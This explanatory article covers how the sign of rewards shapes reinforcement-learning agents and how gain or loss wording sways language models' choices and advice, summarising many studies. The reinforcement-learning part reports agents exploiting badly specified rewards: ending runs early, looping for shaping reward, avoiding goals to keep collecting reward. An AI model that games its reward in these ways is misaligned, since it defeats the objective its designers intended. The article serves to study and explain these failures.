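Wording can also change an outcome by changing how people experience it. Tversky and Kahneman note that a loss may hurt less when a person thinks of it as the cost of some benefit. Similarly, a patient who hears that 15% of people die after an operation may be more afraid for a week than one who hears that 85% survive. That fear is part of the outcome, so the patient can reasonably prefer the gentler wording. But the fear would justify choosing a different treatment only if a week of extra fear outweighed the medical advantages of the operation.

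## When does it matter whether an agent's rewards are positive or negative?

The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so subtracting the same amount from every reward, even if this turns gains into losses, doesn't change which behaviour is best when every run has the same length or runs never end. If the agent can end the run, the subtraction may change which behaviour is best. Even when the best behaviour stays the same, the agent may learn differently, because most learning algorithms start from estimates close to zero.

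### When a constant makes no difference

Suppose the designer adds a constant c to the reward at every step. A run of T steps with an original return of G now has a return of

G + c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = G + c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

If every run lasts the same number of steps, adding a constant c to every reward changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, with γ = 0.9 and runs of 10 steps, every policy's expected return changes by 6.51c. The ranking also stays the same if the length is random, provided the agent cannot influence it, as with a machine that has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step whatever it does.

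In an endless run, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the gain approaches c/(1 − γ), which is 10c when γ is 0.9. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves the same result one action at a time. If the designer adds (1 − γ)k to every reward, the value of every state (the expected return from there on) rises by k. Each action then gains (1 − γ)k immediately and γk from the next state, for a total of k. Since every action gains the same amount, the agent has no reason to change its choice.

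In both cases the constant changes only how the designer describes the objective. An agent that loses 1 at every step has the same best policy as one that gains 1 at every step.

### Runs that the agent can end

If the agent's actions determine T, a positive constant rewards it for continuing and a negative constant rewards it for stopping.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a goal is three steps away. Reaching the goal on the third step gives a reward of 5 and ends the run, and all other rewards are zero. The agent can also stay where it is forever. Going straight to the goal has a return of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, and staying has a return of 0. If the designer adds c to the reward at every step, including the last, the return from going straight to the goal becomes 4.05 + 2.71c, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the return from staying becomes 10c.

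The agent can also end the run on the first step by driving off a ledge, which incurs a damage penalty of 2 and gives a return of c − 2.

| Constant added to each step | Go to the goal | Stay for ever | Drive off the ledge | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6.76 | 10 | −1 | Stay |
| 0 | 4.05 | 0 | −2 | Goal |
| −1 | 1.34 | −10 | −3 | Goal |
| −5 | −9.50 | −50 | −7 | Ledge |

Changing the constant reward per step from −1 to +1 adds 20 to the return from staying but only 5.42 to the return from going to the goal, so the agent stays. At −5, the agent drives off the ledge because doing so avoids 8.55 in later step penalties, more than the 6.05 it loses by missing the goal and damaging itself.

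Going to the goal is better than staying whenever c is below 5/9, or about 0.56, so the sign of the rewards does not determine the agent's choice. At c = 0.5, the agent receives a positive reward at every step whichever it does, but it still goes to the goal because that is worth 5.41, compared with 5 for staying. Zero matters here only because the agent receives nothing after the run ends, so it compares the rewards it could still collect with zero.

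Designers sometimes rely on the sign of a reward to set an agent's goal. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes tasks in which every step gives the same reward. If that reward is positive, the agent should make the run last as long as possible, and if it is negative, the agent should end the run as soon as it can. The standard test problem Cart Pole gives +1 for each step on which a pole stays upright, while Mountain Car, another standard test problem, gives −1 for each step until a car reaches the top of a hill.

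The effect can also ruin a task by accident. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State…*, trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum. Each run ended if the pendulum fell. The original rewards were positive, up to 10 per step, and one standard algorithm achieved an average return of 8,662. After Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, the same algorithm achieved 36 on the original scale. The highest possible reward was now zero, so the agent did best by letting the pendulum fall, which ended the run and stopped the negative rewards.

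A real robot behaved similarly. It hung from a bar and had to swing with all its joints moving together. Its rewards were always negative, and a run ended in failure if the motors drew too much current. With the usual treatment of endings, the robot learned to fail as quickly as possible.

Kobayashi maintains that the constant leaves the best policy unchanged in theory, and attributes these failures to the learning algorithm, which assigns zero value to whatever follows the end of a run. But the theory does not cover a constant added only until the agent ends the run. If nothing follows the end, zero is the correct value, and failing quickly can be the best policy for the rewards the designer wrote. The subtraction therefore changed the objective in the pendulum task.

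### Paying for the time after the end

A designer can fix the problem by treating the end of a run as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which gives a reward at every later step. This reward is originally zero, so if the designer adds c to the other rewards, it must become c.

Every run then lasts forever, so adding c to the reward at each step raises every run's return by 10c. In the example, the agent collects 2.71c of this on its way to the goal and the other 7.29c in the absorbing state. With c = +1, the goal is worth 14.05, staying 10 and the ledge 8. With c = −5, they are worth −45.95, −50 and −52. For any c, the goal is 4.05 better than staying, and staying is 2 better than the ledge, as they were before the designer added c.

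The designer can get the same effect without letting the program run forever by adding a single extra reward of γc/(1 − γ), which is 9c in this example, on the last step. If runs have a time limit and no discounting, the designer can instead add c for every unused step.

Kobayashi's remedy is to deliberately undervalue endings, whether rewards are positive or negative. In the pendulum task, it achieved an average return of 8,132 with negative rewards and 9,358 with positive ones. The remedy works well when most endings are failures, but it can slow learning when an ending means success, because the agent keeps looking for something better.

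### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to add rewards that vary from one step to the next, for example to guide an agent towards a distant goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to avoid such failures. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

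F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps, the potential of each state in between enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the two ends:

total added = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

In an endless run with bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero. In a run that can end, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, the return of every run from the same starting state changes by −Φ(first state), which the agent cannot affect.

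Suppose the designer in the earlier example gives a reward of 2 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. Going straight to the goal is then worth 5.42 + 4.05 = 9.47. Stepping forward and back forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.53, so the agent never reaches the goal.

The designer could instead set the potential to −2 times the number of steps remaining, which gives −6 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward now adds 0.9 × (−4) + 6 = 2.4, and a step back adds 0.9 × (−6) + 4 = −1.4. Stepping forward and back forever adds (2.4 − 0.9 × 1.4)/(1 − 0.81) = 6. Going straight to the goal also adds 6, for a total of 10.05, which is again 4.05 more than the loop earns. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop can still collect extra reward under this scheme, but no more than any other run.

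Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change of this kind, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, preserves the best policies in every possible environment. Other additions may still be safe if the designer knows how the environment works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if the returns from two reward functions differ by the same constant on every possible run, potential-based shaping can turn one function into the other.

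Müller and Kudenko note that adding a constant c to every reward is the special case of potential-based shaping in which every state has a potential of c/(γ − 1). For c = 1 and γ = 0.9, this potential is −10, and an ordinary step adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. But a final state must have a potential of zero, so the last step adds 10. The difference of 9 is the same extra reward that fixed the goal example.

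If final states have nonzero potentials, the leftover term depends on where the run ends and can change the best policy. Some designers accept this deliberately. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that gives a reward only at the goal. With zero potential at every final state, all runs that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. To learn faster, the paper's method initially gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy, and a later stage restores convergence to the original best policy.

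### Survival bias in imitation learning

In imitation learning, an agent learns from examples of an expert's behaviour, and the designer may choose the sign of the rewards without noticing. One popular method trains a classifier to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert, then rewards the agent for actions with a high D. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. Both increase with D, so they rank single actions the same way, but they have opposite effects on an agent that can end the run.

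Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, use the term "survival bias" for the effect of positive rewards, where the agent avoids finishing its task so that it can keep collecting them. Suppose every expert action pays R and every other action pays nothing. An agent could copy the expert until one step before the end, then alternate between wrong and right actions forever. With discount factor γ, it gives up R now and receives γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²) later. This is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618, and designers usually choose a γ close to 1.

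Negative rewards create the opposite problem, termination bias, in which the agent looks for the quickest way to end the run. Jena and colleagues tested both in five small grid worlds. In the empty room and the locked-door task, a run could end early only at the goal, while in the other three it could also end early at a wrong ending. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded.

| Reward | Empty room | Key and locked door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Goal near lava |
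|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward after the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The constant rewards came from a classifier fixed at D = 0.5, so they carried no information about the expert. The agent that received −0.69 per step still reached the goal in the empty room every time, because that was the only way to stop the negative rewards. An agent that succeeds at such a task may therefore have learned nothing from the expert. When the room had four doors, any of which ended the run, the same agent opened the red door only 38% of the time.

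One of the methods in the table corrects the bias by adding an absorbing state whose reward the agent learns from the expert's examples. Jena and colleagues say it performs poorly because it doesn't distinguish between endings. A wrong door leads to the same rewarding state as the right one, so the agent may choose either.

The paper's own formula, log D − log(1 − D), is positive when the classifier rates an action as more likely to be the expert's than not, and negative otherwise. If a perfect classifier gives a reward of R for each expert action and −R for any other, neither looping nor quitting early is better than following the expert. Each success rate comes from only 60 test runs, so chance could explain the difference between 93% and 97%, but it could not explain the failure of positive rewards.

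Changing the reward from +0.69 to −0.69 shifts it by a constant, which changes the objective in runs that the agent can end. Survival bias and termination bias result from this change, so a perfect learner would show them too.

### How the sign affects exploration

Adding a constant to every reward can affect learning even when it doesn't change the best policy. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times its highest estimate for the next state, where γ is the discount factor. Müller and Kudenko show that if all estimates start at the same value, the first update raises an estimate only when the reward is greater than (1 − γ) times that value.

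Designers usually start an agent's estimates of each action's reward at or near zero, so a positive reward raises an estimate and a negative one lowers it. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. If its first action gives a reward of −1, that action's estimate falls below those of the untried actions, so the agent tries those next. If the reward is +1, the estimate rises above the others and the agent repeats the action, perhaps without ever discovering that another would give +2.

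Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) developed this idea for neural networks in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. In an endless run, adding b to every reward shifts the true values by b/(1 − γ), while the starting estimates stay near zero. The estimates are therefore too high (optimistic) when b is negative, which encourages exploration, and too low (pessimistic) when b is positive, so the agent keeps choosing familiar actions.

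Wiewiora (2011) gives an exact version of this equivalence for potential-based shaping. An agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with estimates raised by the potential Φ. Bahrpeyma adds that this holds for agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action and choose by comparing those estimates. It may not hold exactly for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

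An agent's starting estimates can matter a great deal. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as its potential, which should be the best possible guidance. The agent learned the task with starting estimates of 0 or 0.01, but with −1 or 1 it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

Sun and colleagues found the predicted pattern in several kinds of task. In five exploration problems, subtracting 0.5 from every reward helped a standard agent. Adding a positive bonus for unfamiliar states, which designers use to encourage exploration, made the agent perform worse. The bonus helped only after the researchers subtracted enough to make it negative. When agents learned from a fixed set of recorded data and could not explore, adding a positive constant to the rewards helped and adding a negative one hurt.

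They also stated that adding a constant to every reward never changes the best policy, but Müller and Kudenko point out that this overlooks runs that end. Some of the exploration tasks ended at a goal, so a negative constant also gave the agent more reason to finish quickly. In a simple maze where the goal is the only exit, the negative constant doesn't change the best route, because discounting already favours the shortest one. A large enough positive constant would make the agent avoid the goal.

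The same difficulty affects a more recent experiment. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained an agent to control a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for a solution by repeatedly varying and combining candidates. The algorithm had to find a hidden string of n bits, and the agent decided how many candidates to try in each round. The agent's reward for each round was the improvement minus the number of candidates tested. The table shows how many candidates the learned policies needed to test per bit, so lower is better.

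| Constant added to each reward | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 5.65 | 6.79 | 7.89 | 8.55 |
| +1 | 5.66 | 6.81 | 7.89 | 8.60 |
| None | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| −1 | 4.99 | 5.68 | 6.58 | 7.04 |
| −3 | 5.05 | 5.42 | 5.98 | 6.48 |
| −5 | 5.00 | 5.52 | 5.67 | 6.12 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploration. For strings of 100 bits, the agent's policy changed much more during training with a constant of −3 than without one. Making the agent choose at random in up to half of its decisions had not solved the problem.

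However, each run ended when the algorithm found the string or ran out of time, so the constant also changed the objective. A constant of −5 penalises the agent for every round as well as every test, which favours fewer and larger rounds. The constant may have compensated for the discount factor of 0.99, which makes the penalties of a long search count for little. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the discount and added no constant, the agent needed 6.03 tests per bit for 300 bits, slightly fewer than with the best constant in the table. The experiment shows that negative constants can help, but not whether they help by improving exploration or by improving the objective.

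### When the wrong rewards still work

The sign of the rewards can also matter much less than a designer expects. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot try anything new. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recordings of a simulated one-legged robot whose task was to hop forward quickly without falling. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1.

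Multiplying rewards by −1 reverses the ranking of policies, so it changes the agent's objective. Yet agents trained on the wrong rewards often did better than the policy that produced the recordings, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. They also kept the robot upright for longer. Li and colleagues found similar results with five algorithms and dozens of sets of recordings.

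Li and colleagues' explanation has two parts. Offline algorithms are deliberately pessimistic about anything absent from the recordings, so the agent tries to remain in familiar situations for as long as possible, which they call a survival instinct. Unlike survival bias, it doesn't require positive rewards. The recordings also tend to favour good behaviour, because people usually stop recording when a robot falls or a run goes badly, so an agent that stays within the recordings avoids those failures.

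In a small grid world, for example, the true reward was +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. An agent that copied the recorded actions failed, but a pessimistic algorithm learned the same successful policy from zero, random and reversed rewards, because it could remain in familiar states only by reaching the key.

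Li and colleagues prove that if the recordings are biased in this helpful way, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm comes close to the best policy for the true rewards. They recommend training agents on wrong rewards as a control, since good performance on a standard set of recordings may have little to do with the rewards. More varied recordings can make the agent depend more on correct rewards, because they give it more ways to do the wrong thing while staying close to what was recorded. If the recordings are biased towards behaviour the designer does not want, even the correct rewards may fail to produce the right policy.

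## Do language models choose differently under gain and loss wording?

Many language models choose differently under gain and loss wording, and the effect can be very large when they answer immediately. Models that reason before answering are much more consistent when arithmetic settles the choice, but when it doesn't, their advice can still change with the wording. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported a framing effect in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Later experiments cover general-purpose models up to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their results may not hold for newer models.

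### Models that answer at once

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four problems built like the disease problem. The stakes were 600 people in an outbreak, a reserve fund of 600,000 dollars, 600 pieces of municipal equipment or 600 hectares of forest. The safe option kept a third of the total for certain, and the risky option kept either everything or nothing. Each problem had a gain version and a loss version, and each model answered every version 30 times in separate conversations.

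In some runs, the model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. The cards covered matters such as cost, timing, reliability and the worst case. The table shows how often, without cards, each model took the safe option, and how many percentage points lower that share was under the loss wording.

| Model | Safe option, gain wording | Safe option, loss wording | Gap with no cards | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 3 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
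|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models showed the usual human pattern of caution about gains and risk-taking about losses. Most of the gaps are far larger than the 24 points DeKay found in people with the original pattern of descriptions. However, the human percentages are the share of people who chose an option, while a model's percentage is how often one system gave the same answer to the same prompt.

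Of the 18 gaps measured when models had cards to read, 17 were smaller than the same model's gap without cards. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with four cards, which had a larger gap than with none. Chandramouli and Gernand decided before most of the runs to count a gap as small if it was reliably within 10 points, and only two of the 18 met that standard (GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two).

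The cards may also have narrowed the gaps without making the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, giving it later or less certain timing, extra side effects and a failure that affected more people. A model that leaned towards the gamble under the loss wording therefore had new reasons to choose the safe option. The models with cards also answered in two stages instead of one, which could explain part of the drop in the gap between no cards and two. The format was the same for two and four cards, and from two to four the gap narrowed in four models and widened in two.

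Most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak problem. When the safe option was that 400 people "will die for certain", these models chose it in 73% and 66% of runs with cards, compared with at least 96.7% for every other version. Without this problem, their gaps with cards were at most 3 points. The models may have responded to the mention of deaths or to the resemblance to a famous experiment. The two versions also may not describe exactly the same outcomes, as Mandel argued about the original, because one gives only the number of people saved and the other only the number who die.

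Small changes in phrasing also affected the gap. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of four of the problems, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. Without cards, the gap differed between paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Testing one problem in one wording can therefore give a badly misleading estimate.

A group of 198 students answered the same problems and could open up to four cards. When they opened one card or none, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points less often under the loss wording. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. But the gain problems always came before the loss problems and covered different topics, and the students chose how much to read, so the comparison can't show that reading more made them less sensitive to wording.

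### Gambles that a model can calculate

None of those six models reasoned before answering. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared models that do with models that don't, using three pairs of gambles:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

They put these to 20 models and to 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were widely used systems. Of these seven, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved as conversational models. The other 13 models came from the open Qwen and Olmo families, and six of those were checkpoints saved partway through Olmo's training.

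Ge and colleagues mainly compared choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. Across all the questions, the choices of the three leading reasoning models correlated with this agent's at 0.86 to 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and only 0.14 for people, probably because the researchers had picked problems in which people tend not to choose by average payoff.

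Reasoning models were also nearly unaffected by the order of the options or by the switch between gains and losses. Conversational models were sensitive to both, and more sensitive than people to the switch. However, the "loss frame" in this experiment turned a chance of winning 5,000 into a chance of losing 5,000, so the two versions were different lotteries, unlike the two versions of the disease problem.

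The score for consistency between frames reflects this. If p(gain) and p(loss) are the shares of answers that choose the first option in each version, the score is

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

An agent therefore gets a perfect score by reversing its choice when gains become losses. In the second pair, the payoff maximiser takes the gamble for gains (an average of 4,000 against 3,500) and the sure loss for losses. An agent that follows prospect theory with the 1992 parameters takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss, which also gets a perfect score. So does an agent that tosses a coin every time. An agent that takes the sure option in both versions scores zero.

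When Ge and colleagues fitted a model to the human choices, the answers about losses looked almost random. Random answers keep the score from falling very low, so people's fairly good score is weak evidence that wording has little effect on them. The reasoning models' result is stronger evidence because they also matched the payoff maximiser, so they must have compared the averages correctly for losses as well as gains.

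Training may be part of the cause. In all three matched pairs of open models, two from Qwen and one from Olmo, the version trained for mathematical reasoning was closer to the payoff maximiser than the version trained for conversation. In the Olmo models, the difference appeared in the earliest stage of fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, and the later stages had no systematic effect. Olmo's smaller conversational model had started from a checkpoint of its reasoning counterpart, which suggests that training for conversation can weaken the effect of training for reasoning.

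Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The leading conversational models moved much closer to human choices and further from the payoff maximiser, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed only moderately. Some change is reasonable, because 20 payoffs give only a rough idea of the underlying probabilities. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the payoff maximiser, but asking for a mathematical one often undid part of the improvement. Ge and colleagues caution that three pairs of gambles were too few to work out how these influences combine.

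### Requests for advice

People who ask a model for advice rarely supply every payoff and probability. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 240 invented scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal matters. In one, a user with 20,000 dollars in savings is considering investing 8,000 in a friend's startup and asks what to do. The gain version mentions a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version mentions a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one. Each scenario also had a neutral version, and each version was written with four different probabilities, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

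Seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Changed directly between yes and no | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
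| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |
| All seven | 32.4% | 0.6% | 0.29 |

Almost all the changes (98%) were to or from "uncertain". Between the gain wording and the loss wording, 1,301 answers went from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these were 92% of the changes, so when the advice changed, the loss wording nearly always made it less favourable. Three people who didn't know which version they were reading also rated the answers to the loss wording as presenting more risk, by about a quarter of a point.

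Gain and loss wording changes the models' answers more than ordinary variation between runs can explain. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two answers to the same prompt differed 7.1% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss versions differed 34.3% of the time.

A change in advice is not always a mistake, because most of the scenarios leave out what the user values and how much they could gain or lose, so several answers may be defensible. A human adviser might also take the words "will not lead to a positive outcome" as a sign that the user has doubts, much as Sher and McKenzie's participants drew conclusions from a speaker's wording. Still, two users with the same prospects would often get different advice. Zhang and colleagues point out that advice can be consistent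 and still be bad, and that their scenarios were synthetic and limited to single exchanges.

### Why reasoning models can do well on gambles and still change their advice

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in both experiments, closely followed the average payoff in the gambles but changed its recommendation in about a third of the advice scenarios. GPT-5 also changed its recommendation in a third of them, although GPT-5.1 was among the models closest to the payoff maximiser. These results are compatible because the tasks differ in three ways.

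A model can solve the gambles by arithmetic. An 80% chance of 5,000 is worth 4,000 on average, which is more than 3,500, and any model that calculates this has a reason to ignore the rest of the prompt. The startup scenario gives a probability but not the size of the possible gain or loss, so the model can't calculate an average and has to judge how attractive the investment sounds.

The advice task also allows the answer "uncertain". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores how good an action seems from 0 to 100, and answers "no" below 40, "yes" above 60 and "uncertain" from 40 to 60. If the loss wording lowers every score by 10 points, a case at 45 changes from "uncertain" to "no", and a case at 65 changes from "yes" to "uncertain". No case changes from "yes" to "no", because that would take a drop of more than 20 points. A small, consistent effect of wording would therefore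 move many answers into or out of "uncertain" but almost none directly between "yes" and "no", which is the pattern Zhang and colleagues found.

Only the advice experiment reworded the same prospect. The gambles tested whether a model applies the same rule to wins and losses, which is a different requirement from description invariance.

### When the choice stays the same but the probability moves

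Counting only final choices can hide a large effect of wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, TypeSafe's model that picks from a fixed list of answers and gives each a probability, so other software can act on the result directly.

In a version of the original framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 responses to the gain wording and in 97% of the 500 responses to the loss wording. That is a drop of 3 points, compared with 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. But the average probability Jev gave to the risky option was 34 points higher under the loss wording. The confidence score Jev reports, which for two options equals twice the higher probability minus one, fell from about 90% to between 16% and 25%. This means the leading option's probability fell from about 95% to about 60%.

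A company's software might act automatically when the probability is at least 80% and otherwise refer the case to a person. The gain wording would then lead to automatic action and the loss wording to a referral, even though Jev preferred the same option both times.

In an adapted version of the problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses. This time the loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by about 11 points. Imperatrice and colleagues tested only one original problem and one adaptation, so they can't say which direction is typical. Their results apply only to version 1.13.0 of Jev.

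### How much depends on the situation?

Reasoning helps less when all the options have the same average payoff. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested five systems: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario offered a choice between half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points. Payne scored these choices 0, 1 and 2 for risk, then subtracted the average score under the gain wording from the average score under the loss wording. The table gives the lowest and highest of the five results.

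| Scenario | Situation under the gain wording | Situation under the loss wording | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | Tied with two minutes left | 15 points behind with two minutes left | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | A chance to expand control | Rival forces threaten the country's territory | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | A chance to strengthen claims at sea | Rival forces hold waters that belong to the country | +0.23 to +0.44 |
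| Trade route | A chance to expand economic influence | The country is losing access to vital routes | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Business merger | A chance to grow | The company is losing customers to rivals | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | Openings in growing fields | Layoffs in a declining industry | −0.60 to −0.37 |

The models took more risks under the loss wording in the game and the two territorial disputes, and fewer in the career problem. Payne concludes that models have learned human habits of judgement along with human language, and that different kinds of story trigger different habits.

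A simpler explanation is that many of the stories describe different circumstances. A coach who is 15 points behind with two minutes left has good reason to gamble, and someone whose industry is collapsing has good reason to accept a guaranteed job. Facts like these might change the choices of an agent with fully settled values, so the results don't isolate the effect of wording.

Payne's French version of the border dispute comes closer to changing only the description. Under the gain wording, the systems chose to negotiate in 67.5% of decisions in English but 40% in French. Under the loss wording, the share was about 25% in both languages.

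The systems with extended reasoning were no less affected than the others, which seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' results. But Payne's options all have the same average value, half a point. In the military scenarios, o3 worked out these averages about 85% of the time. A reasoning model that calculates correctly finds the options tied, so it must choose based on something else in the story.

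Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical symbols. In 396 of 400 responses, the answer was that the options were equal. When the models had to pick one, they always chose the certain option under both frames. Payne takes this as evidence that the framing effect comes from language. However, o3's worked answers use a linear value function, which makes the options equal by definition. The models may have solved a problem that already specified how to value the outcomes.

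### Copying people's choices

Training text contains many reports of how people choose, including experiments on their biases. Yechiam and Tarabeih examined whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy such reports. They asked each model to accept or reject coin tosses that would win $6 or lose between $2 and $10, and estimated its loss aversion (λ) from the answers.

GPT-4o weighted losses only slightly more than gains (λ = 1.09) when the prompt contained no other text. Its λ rose to 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which reports strong loss aversion in people, and was 1.04 with an abstract reporting no significant loss aversion. Qwen's λ moved in the same direction but much less, to 1.17 and 1.05. The full text of the two papers affected GPT-4o less than the abstracts did, giving λ values of 1.52 and 1.08.

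Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so a model that copied the abstract may just have followed instructions. The experiment also changed only the prompt, not the training data, where one paper among billions of documents may have far less influence.

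Other experiments are better evidence that the copying is superficial. In one, a prompt described an invented study whose participants were either loss averse or inclined to take even bets. GPT-4o became more loss averse after reading about the loss-averse group, and the size of the study made almost no difference (the loss-aversion coefficient λ was 1.26 with 10,583 participants and 1.22 with 43).

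In another experiment, the models learned that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People who value the currencies equally would be expected to prefer the 12 Tenits. Both models still became more willing to take a certain payment in Tenits than in Tanas, and GPT-4o's explanations always attributed a preference for Tenits to people. The tendency weakened when the certain payment was worth only half as much as the alternative, so the models gave some weight to the value they would give up by copying people's apparent preference.

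Familiarity with famous experiments can also make a model look more rational than it is. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a well-known problem about whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. The combination can't be more likely than the job alone. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the classic version and wrong in all 500 responses to an adapted one. Across 30 further versions, it was wrong 54% of the time. Doing well on a classic framing problem is therefore weak evidence that wording won't affect a model's answers elsewhere.

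Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may be another source of bias. Itay Itzhak and colleagues found in 2024 that it can strengthen some biases, including the extra appeal of sure outcomes, which many people use to explain the Allais pattern.

### Putting probabilities into a standard form

One remedy is to remove the difference in wording before the model sees it. Zhang and colleagues replaced both the gain and the loss statement with a single sentence giving the chances of a positive outcome and of no positive outcome. On the 32 conversational scenarios, this reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the difference in risk ratings disappeared.

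The result follows almost directly from the method, because once both versions contain the same sentence, the model receives the same prompt twice and any remaining difference comes from variation between runs. The rate of 6.7% is close to the 7.1% for repeated prompts. Using the same wording for both versions is the standard-form strategy that Kahneman and Tversky recommended to people, except that a program can apply it every time.

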